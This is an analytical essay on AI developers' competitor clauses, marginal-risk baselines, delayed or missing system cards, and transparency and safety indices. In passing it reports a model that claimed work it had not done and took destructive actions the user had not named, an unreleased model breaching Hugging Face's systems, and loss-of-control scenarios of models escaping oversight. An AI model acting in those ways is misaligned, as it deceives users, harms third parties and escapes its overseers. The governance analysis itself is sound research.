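Several developers, including Anthropic, have adopted competitor clauses, which make their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), identifies stated or implied clauses in at least six safety frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and Freund, who wrote the brief with three others, later analysed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

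The clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, a second weakly protected model may add only a little risk.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

To calculate marginal risk, a developer estimates the total risk with its model in the world and subtracts the risk in a baseline without it. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, because it shows how much difference a model makes. It is also usually easier than estimating absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without a tool.

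The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 12 percent of people who attempt a certain kind of attack would succeed with the help of a new, weakly protected model. The figures here are invented:

| Baseline | Attackers who succeed in the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 10 points |
| The models of a fixed earlier year | 5% | 7 points |
| The company's own previous model | 8% | 4 points |
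| A rival's current model | 11% | 1 point |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. The first two baselines are fixed. The third changes whenever the company releases a model, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that the comparison doesn't show. The fourth depends on other companies. If the rival removes a safeguard and its figure rises to 12 percent, the new model adds no risk by this measure, even though it is no safer than before.

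Nuclear energy and transport also use marginal risk, but Williams and colleagues say that using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company convincing a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The closest parallel they find is in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

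### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. It applies when another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on these conditions:

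- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has occurred.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI gives the purpose of the last condition as avoiding a race to the bottom on safety.

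OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause a little differently from the framework itself. It mentions only systems that a rival has released, while the framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. The difference matters because outsiders can test a released model but usually know little about an internal one. The announcement also leaves out the promise to share information. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the sentence in which OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements, which sounds much broader without the conditions that follow it.

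The conditions are real restrictions, but they include no numbers. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk or how much more protective its safeguards must remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, considers the new framework's overall structure more sensible than the old one's. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

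In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has no competitor clause. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, so that document's competitor clause remains in effect. But if OpenAI used the clause to lower safeguards on a model that the newer document covers, the remaining risk would still have to be acceptable before deployment.

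OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the competitor clause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical and still linked to the April 2025 framework.

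OpenAI acted more strictly that summer than the clause would suggest. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and tightened the isolation of its research systems. It gave the dangers of its own models as the reason for these steps and did not mention its rivals' safeguards.

### Google DeepMind: one sentence removed, other comparisons kept

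Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework did not mention competitors' safeguards. In version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, the company added a sentence, quoted by Williams and colleagues, saying that whether it followed its own protocols could depend on whether other developers had similar ones. The sentence was broader than OpenAI's clause, which concerns the level of safeguards in one capability area. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025.

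Williams and colleagues point out that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still allowed comparisons with rivals. The company could adjust its recommended security level if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some protections reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones. Both passages remain in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, which was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in July.

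Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind decides whether a model has reached a misuse threshold by comparing the expected harm with a world without generative AI, so competitors' models don't affect the result. Once a model has reached the threshold, the company decides whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In making that decision, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. For example, it says that if similarly capable models have few mitigations, releasing another probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind can therefore accept the risk of a model it has classified as dangerous partly because competitors' safeguards are weak.

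Google DeepMind's rule for security works similarly. The company recommends a security level for each threshold, but it can also judge its security adequate if, for example, it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Under OpenAI's clause, matching a weaker rival would not be enough.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to deploy a model that poses risks from automated AI research or from misalignment (pursuing unintended goals), the considerations it lists include how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave, but not what rivals have released. It can still take rivals into account when deciding on security. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI capabilities, the company recommends RAND's security level 4, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

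These passages do not require Google DeepMind to disclose that a comparison with a rival influenced its decision. However, a rival's weak protections are only one of several factors, and an internal governance body must still find the remaining risk acceptable. Version 3.1 also tightened some requirements. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the update raised the security standard for misuse risks and was an improvement overall, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

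### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, a rival's model could affect whether a threshold applied. Version 1.1 based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. According to the definition quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

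Suppose Meta and another company release equally capable models, either of which would let someone carry out the same attack. If either company withdrew its model, the attacker could use the other one. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so on a literal reading neither reaches the threshold, even though the attack would not be possible if both models had been withheld. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

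Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. A developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones could face a similar claim, and its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it foresaw the danger.

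Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 and called the new version "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model reaches the High threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Two companies' models can both contribute substantially, so a rival's release no longer takes Meta's model below the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

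Meta still uses the old phrase "uniquely enable" in one of its two criteria for the Critical threshold. A model is Critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. A model whose deployment would not uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario can still be High.

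Meta also continues to compare each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests. It promises to publish the results for these models alongside those for the new one. This kind of comparison gives readers information without reducing what Meta has to do.

| Developer | Latest framework identified | Where a rival's model can matter | Where the baseline is fixed |
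|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, in use in September 2026 | Level of safeguards required for High or Critical capability | Help for novices with biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | Acceptance of misuse risk; security of model weights | Thresholds for misuse, compared with a world without generative AI |
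| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 | One route to the Critical threshold | Which outcomes count as "net new", compared with tools other than general-purpose AI |

Microsoft and Amazon have looser provisions. Williams and colleagues found that both companies compare a model's help with that of existing tools, which may include other companies' models.

The public would be most likely to hear about a company using its clause if that company were OpenAI, which promises to acknowledge any change. Meta promises to explain its deployment decisions in a report on each major release. Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause, so their objections are predictions about how the clauses would work.

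### The case for lowering safeguards

A safeguard's value depends on how much harm it prevents. In the invented example above, 11 percent of attackers succeed with the rival's model. Suppose that full safeguards would hold the new model's figure to 3 percent. If all attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it freely, they will use it, and 11 percent will succeed however well the new model is protected. Without the safeguards, 12 percent would succeed, so the safeguards reduce the total by one percentage point.

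Anthropic and OpenAI both made this argument in their frameworks. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, lowering Anthropic's own protections would add little risk. OpenAI writes that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk.

Meanwhile, safeguards place a heavy burden on developers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and says that securing its research systems has delayed its work. Filters can also block legitimate researchers. A company that accepts these burdens alone may lose customers to the careless rival, leaving more people using the less protected model. The company could instead spend the money on protections that work regardless of what others do.

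The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards, and the rival cannot recall the copies. If another developer's model has the same abilities, spending heavily to protect its weights from theft prevents little misuse. Other companies can also test an open model directly instead of guessing what it can do.

Companies may also worry about falling behind, although Williams and colleagues found no framework that gives this as a reason. They add that strong safeguards can bring commercial benefits, such as customers' trust, better preparation for regulation and some reputational protection after an incident.

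### Three judgements a developer has to get right

Before it can rely on this argument, a developer must establish three things, and Williams and colleagues think each is difficult.

First, the company must determine that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model definitely required them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on system cards and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and may describe tests that are not comparable. Testing the rival's model directly would help, and companies have sometimes tested each other's models.

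Next, it must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. The rival may keep some of them secret, and outsiders may not be able to infer them from the model's behaviour. Two companies can also achieve the same protection with different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a rival's.

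Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. To do so, it must define "meaningful" and estimate which protections it can reduce and by how much.

Mistakes at these steps may not cancel out, because a company under pressure to release a model has a motive to overestimate its rival's capabilities and underestimate its rival's safeguards. Both errors favour lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to rigorously confirm the situation addresses the first two steps, but OpenAI does not describe how it would confirm it.

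### When total risk stays the same

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to an equally capable rival's level without increasing total risk. They do not present the list as complete.

The first is that attackers must already know the rival's model can help them. Williams and colleagues question this, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public, and an attacker may just try the best-known model. Suppose only half of the attackers in the example know about the rival's model. With full safeguards on the new model, 11 percent of the informed half and 3 percent of the other half succeed, for an average of 7 percent. Without the safeguards, 12 percent of all attackers succeed, so the increase is five percentage points instead of one.

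Attackers must also be able to switch models easily. They usually can, but running an open model can take computing power and technical skill that an attacker lacks. An attacker who already uses a company's chatbot needs neither if that company removes its filters.

The remaining condition is that the models have no complementarities, meaning that attackers gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. One model may be better at planning and the other at writing code, so adding a second weakly protected model could enable an attack that neither could support alone.

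The substitution argument fails more clearly for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or assists a suicide attempt, the user did not seek out the least protected model. The number of people harmed depends on how many use each model and how often that model causes harm. When a company with many users weakens its protections, it exposes those users to more risk, whatever its rivals do. Williams and colleagues think the same may apply to structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes institutions and incentives.

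It also fails for loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's oversight. An escape at one company does not make an escape at another unnecessary, as an attacker's use of one model might make another model redundant. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of such an event. With two of them, assuming the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

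1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199,

or almost 2 percent. It could be worse if several escaped models exchanged code or strategies. Google DeepMind's decision to leave rivals out of its deployment test for these risks fits this reasoning. OpenAI's clause applies to all the categories its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, so there the protection depends on the company's assessment of overall risk.

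### Gradual and sudden erosion

Even if every company made these judgements correctly, safeguards could weaken across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen gradually or suddenly.

In the gradual case, each company makes decisions that add only a little risk. Suppose that five developers each make four such decisions, and every decision raises the total risk by 2 percent of its level at that moment. After 20 decisions the total is

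1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

times what it was, an increase of about 49 percent. Each company contributed only about 8 percent and could truthfully call each of its decisions minor.

The result depends on the baseline. If no decision may raise risk by more than 5 percent over the current level, all 20 decisions pass. If the total increase since a fixed date may not exceed 5 percent, the third decision fails because it would bring the increase to 6.1 percent. OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk does not specify which baseline to use.

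Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned of this danger in June 2025. It said that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that harmonised practices might help, though it remains unclear what those practices should be.

The sudden route needs only one careless developer. Take three imaginary companies whose protections score 80, 75 and 40, and suppose that A and B have clauses with OpenAI's conditions. If C's model is highly capable, A and B may be able to lower their safeguards to just above C's:

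| Developer | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 75 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 3 | 3 |

The average falls from 65 to 41, although C has changed nothing.

OpenAI's conditions would prevent some versions of this. A and B could not match or undercut C, so they could not drive each other below 40. They could not act on a rumour about C, weaken safeguards in an unrelated area, or make the change in secret. If the danger is loss of control, an honest assessment should also stop them, because two more models with weak safeguards would clearly add to that danger.

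But the requirement to remain more protective than C sets no minimum margin, so a fall of 38 points satisfies it as well as a fall of five. A and B also assess the effect on total risk themselves. The second of them to weaken its safeguards can more easily argue that this adds little risk, because attackers can already choose between two weakly protected models. The minimum also falls with C's score. If C drops to 30, A and B may drop to 32 and 31 and still rank first and second.

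## Models released without the promised safety documents

Developers have promised to adopt safeguards and to give the public information about their safety tests. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model before publishing a system card for it, or without publishing one at all, and critics accused them of breaking their promises. Whether they did depends on the wording of several voluntary commitments. The first version of the most detailed one applied only to models more powerful than every competitor's.

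### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

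The words "within scope" limit the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as a model stronger than GPT-4 and Claude 2 were at the time. A developer therefore owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than everyone else's. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never owe one, however dangerous its models became. A developer may also no longer owe a report if a rival releases a stronger model first.

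Eight more companies signed in September 2023. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the government then changed the scope to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under this version, each company promises a report whenever it releases a model more powerful than its own previous best, regardless of what competitors have released. It can still release a cheaper or faster model that is less powerful than its best without a report. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, but xAI has not signed.

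xAI did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which the UK government published. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote the relevant passages. The companies promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety work, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. These duties don't depend on which company is ahead, but they do not include a separate report for each model.

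In October 2023, Google had also accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies and agreed to report publicly on its advanced systems' capabilities and limitations. Google's own policy, stated in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), commits it to publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the family becomes generally available.

The White House text sets no deadline, and the Seoul passages don't tie disclosure to the day of a release. People expect a system card to arrive with the model because developers usually publish them together. By July 2025 this practice was common enough that Nolan (2025) called the system card an industry-standard document in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. So when critics call a card late, they are partly comparing one developer with the others.

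### Releases and their documents, 2025 to 2026

| Model | Developer | Release | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | Early 2025 | Card weeks later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Late March 2025 | Six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks later; longer report in late June |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Short card by 9 April; no technical report |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No card; some test results when the model reached ChatGPT |
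| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Risk results at release |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | Risk results at release |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | None at launch; card dated 20 August, about six weeks later |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 9 July 2026, after a limited preview | Detailed card by the same month |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 9 July 2026 | None at launch |
| "Model 2" | Anthropic | Unreleased in mid-August 2026 | Covered in a risk report before any release |

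Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model. On 2 April 2025 it told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming", and it published the model card two weeks later. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reports that Google writes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. This explanation fits Google's policy but not the White House promise, which covers public releases and makes no exception for experimental models.

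Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a good claim to be the strongest model available. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, it led with 1437 points to 1406 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that people prefer the leader in a direct comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)) ≈ 0.54,

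or about 54 percent. The White House test asks about overall power, so one popularity contest can't settle it. But if a lead this narrow counts, a small change in the rankings can decide whether the public is owed a safety report.

Google could defend the timing by saying it had promised no date, but the content was harder to defend. The promised report was supposed to include safety evaluations and adversarial test results, and the experts Gülen cites thought the card left out too much for anyone to assess the model's risks. Google keeps some findings on dangerous capabilities for separate reports. It told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release. If so, the testing may have been adequate, but Google still disclosed too little about it.

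OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety document. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (report carried by AllSides, 2025). OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This reason probably holds under both versions of the White House scope, because GPT-4.1 was neither the industry's strongest model nor OpenAI's.

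The exemption still left users without important safety information. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o in some kinds of programming, and its paid graders preferred the new model's websites 80 percent of the time. Safety results became public when the model came to ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. A model below the frontier in capability can therefore resist some attacks less well than other models from the same developer, which is a reason to publish its safety results.

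Nolan and Kahn mention the delay for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but give no explanation from OpenAI. If the promise covered the tool, the lack of a deadline would again make a breach hard to prove. The question with Meta's Llama 4 is the content of its card, which critics found too short and vague.

xAI launched Grok 4 with benchmark results that placed it ahead of all its current competitors, as VentureBeat reported, but without a card. Had xAI signed the White House commitments, its own marketing would have put the model within scope. Since it hadn't, only the general Seoul promise of transparency applied. A comparison of developers makes Grok 4 look worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's card came sooner. A comparison of each developer with its own promises is less clear, because Google had promised more.

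Some releases met the expectation in full. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined the flagship models of 13 companies and found that four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, had evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. OpenAI's flagship in the study was o3, which it called a frontier model. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it did not call frontier, without prompt disclosure.

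xAI did not remain silent after Grok 4. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviews its documentation for Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also tests for dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Three months later the company launched Grok 4.5 without a card.

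It did so on the same day that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public. The news site Forkast contrasted the two, because OpenAI had published a detailed card describing cases in which its model claimed work it hadn't done and took destructive actions on things the user had not named. Release dates are also less clear than they used to be. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess its capabilities. A promise about "public releases" doesn't clearly cover such a preview.

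The table lists no missing card for Anthropic, and in August 2026 the company went further than the White House promise requires. Its risk report that month described an unreleased model and new concerns about alignment (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). This kind of disclosure informs the public while the company can still reconsider a release.

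A model card published on time may still contain little about safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 percent of them, but categories critical to safety were often present in fewer than half. Among the recent frontier models it reviewed, GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections.

### How a late card comes to look normal

Because the promises set no deadline, other developers' habits become the standard for what counts as late, and those habits can change. Imagine five developers, four of which publish their cards on the day of release while the fifth, the worst of the group, takes 21 days. A year later the delays are 0, 14, 21 and 30 days, and one developer publishes nothing. The company that takes 21 days is now in the middle, although it has not become any faster. A reviewer who treats the middle as normal would now consider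 a three-week delay normal.

The events of 2025 could have encouraged this kind of drift. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta" had published system cards. Shortly before, OpenAI had been weeks late in publishing its card for Deep Research. In mid-April, OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1, two days before Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After xAI released Grok 4 without any safety documents in July, Google could have pointed to two rivals that had launched models with less documentation.

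In August 2025, after the launch of Grok 4, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that the signatories judged the company against the Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay in publishing the model card, the card's thin account of outside evaluations, and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model.

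Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The company had not answered when Fortune asked in April whether the institute had tested the model. The Seoul promise to explain how outsiders are involved has no deadline either, so the company could argue that its late answer was enough.

The lawmakers also asked for rules that would make such arguments harder. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name outside testers and their test dates. With a fixed deadline, a report would be late whether or not a rival had published one.

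Comparisons with other developers can also raise expectations. Critics could call three weeks a delay largely because other companies had published on the day of release. Forkast likewise compared Grok 4.5 with GPT-5.6 to show what the less open company had left out. The effect depends on whether a reviewer compares a developer with its best or worst peers.

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments came with no mechanism for monitoring compliance or informing the public. They therefore turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

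Even OpenAI, which ranked first, only partly met the commitment on public reporting. It failed the indicators for reporting its models' limitations and suitable uses. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which help to sell them. Wang and colleagues counted missing public evidence as a failure, although most of the commitments don't require publication, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. Two scorers agreed on only about 76 percent of the initial judgements, partly because the commitments are vague. The evidence also ends just before OpenAI's late and missing cards of 2025, so the ranking doesn't reflect them.

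### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* introduced a broader measure of disclosure in October 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, which are large AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks, whether or not those developers work at the frontier. The index was meant as a reference point for judging whether individual developers, and the industry as a whole, become more transparent over time.

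Each edition uses 100 indicators, and a company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and what happens after release, such as how people use the model and how the company enforces its rules. Two researchers score each indicator independently, and the company can then respond with corrections or new disclosures.

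| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

In 2025, IBM set a record score of 95 points, while the average fell by 17 points. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, shared last place with 14. Someone who followed only the best score would conclude that disclosure had improved.

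Mistral had the largest fall from the previous edition, from 55 points to 18. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Five large developers appear in all three editions, and their scores follow from the figures and changes that Wan and colleagues report:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Place among the five, 2024 | Place among the five, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 2 | 1 |
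| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 4 | 2 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 | | |

Anthropic, Google and Amazon all moved up in the ranking between 2024 and 2025, even though their scores fell, because Meta and OpenAI lost more points. The five companies' average score returned almost exactly to its 2023 level.

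These five are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2025 they ranked in the middle of the full index, below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid ranking particularly low but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This hypothesis would explain why a ranking might discourage companies from being the worst without doing much to raise the general level of transparency.

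Competition also gives developers a reason to withhold information. Google declined to disclose how much computing power it used for its model, partly because the figure could give competitors an idea of its approach. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary and cited its competitive advantage. Such reasons are more convincing for withholding a model's architecture than for withholding the results of its safety tests.

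### Why the average fell in 2025

The 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed, because between the two editions Wan and colleagues changed the set of companies, most of the indicators, and how they gathered some of the evidence.

Nine companies appear in both editions of the index, and Wan and colleagues give enough figures to work out both scores for eight of them. Those eight averaged 52.9 in 2024 and 47.1 in 2025, a fall of 5.8 points, or about a third of the fall in the overall average. The rest, roughly 11.5 points, came mainly from companies that joined or left the index. The ninth company, AI21 Labs, also lost points, but Wan and colleagues describe its decline as slight.

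The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5 points. The 2024 edition covered only companies that agreed to prepare a report, which probably made the industry look more open than it was. In 2025 Wan and colleagues also scored six companies that had not prepared one, so the lower average may be more accurate.

Changes to the indicators could account for some or all of the remaining 5.8 points. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list those it had trained the model for. Others became easier. For instance, companies had to disclose only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them. Only re-grading the 2024 disclosures against the 2025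 indicators would separate this effect from a change in the companies' behaviour.

Under the new indicators, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other six of the eight companies lost 93 points between them. Stricter questions alone are therefore unlikely to explain a drop as large as Meta's, although they may have lowered some companies' scores more than others'.

How the evidence is gathered also affects the scores. A company that writes its own report can disclose facts that no outsider could find. Such disclosures accounted for much of the improvement in 2024, when companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers compiled the evidence for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports the year before. Anthropic engaged extensively with the researchers afterwards, so its five-point loss may be weak evidence about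 its openness. But fewer companies were willing to take part. Fourteen of the 19 approached in 2024 submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline is specific information that companies used to publish and later cut back or dropped. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta once reported both the type and number of chips it had used, but later reported only the type. It also listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2, but published no similar list for Llama 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how reviewers and automated systems enforced the company's usage rules, with penalties up to a ban, while its o3 card contained far less about enforcement.

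Only some of these losses concern safety. Ten of the index's 100 indicators cover a model's risks and the safeguards built into it. OpenAI lost 14 points overall, yet in 2025 it earned 60 percent of the points for risks and 80 percent of those for safeguards, the same as Anthropic. Google earned 20 percent for risks and 40 percent for safeguards, Meta earned 20 percent for risks and none for safeguards, and xAI earned no points for either. A company's overall score can therefore fall sharply even while it publishes more about its models' risks than most of its competitors do.

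## The AI Safety Index: the same leader and nearly the same score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts disclosures, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades how companies manage risk more broadly. Anthropic has ranked first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, and in the last three its score stayed between 2.64 and 2.67 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Its grade for safety frameworks rose between the third and fourth editions, even though Anthropic dropped its pause commitment during that time.

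### How the institute grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. It uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff gather public material for each indicator, such as system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered in 2026. The staff then arrange the evidence in grading sheets, mostly with one column per company.

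A panel of outside experts reads the sheets. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in each domain that matches their expertise, and decides how much weight to give the indicators within it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. It publishes the domain results as letters and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

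Each letter grade has a value, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's latest score of 2.66 is closest to a B- (2.7), but the institute gives it a C+ (2.3). The overall grades on all four scorecards fit the rule that a company earns a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value.

The rule also resolves an inconsistency in the 2026 report, which gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the written results. The score is just below 2.3, so the grade should be a C. OpenAI had a C+ with 2.31 in the previous edition, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade by one step.

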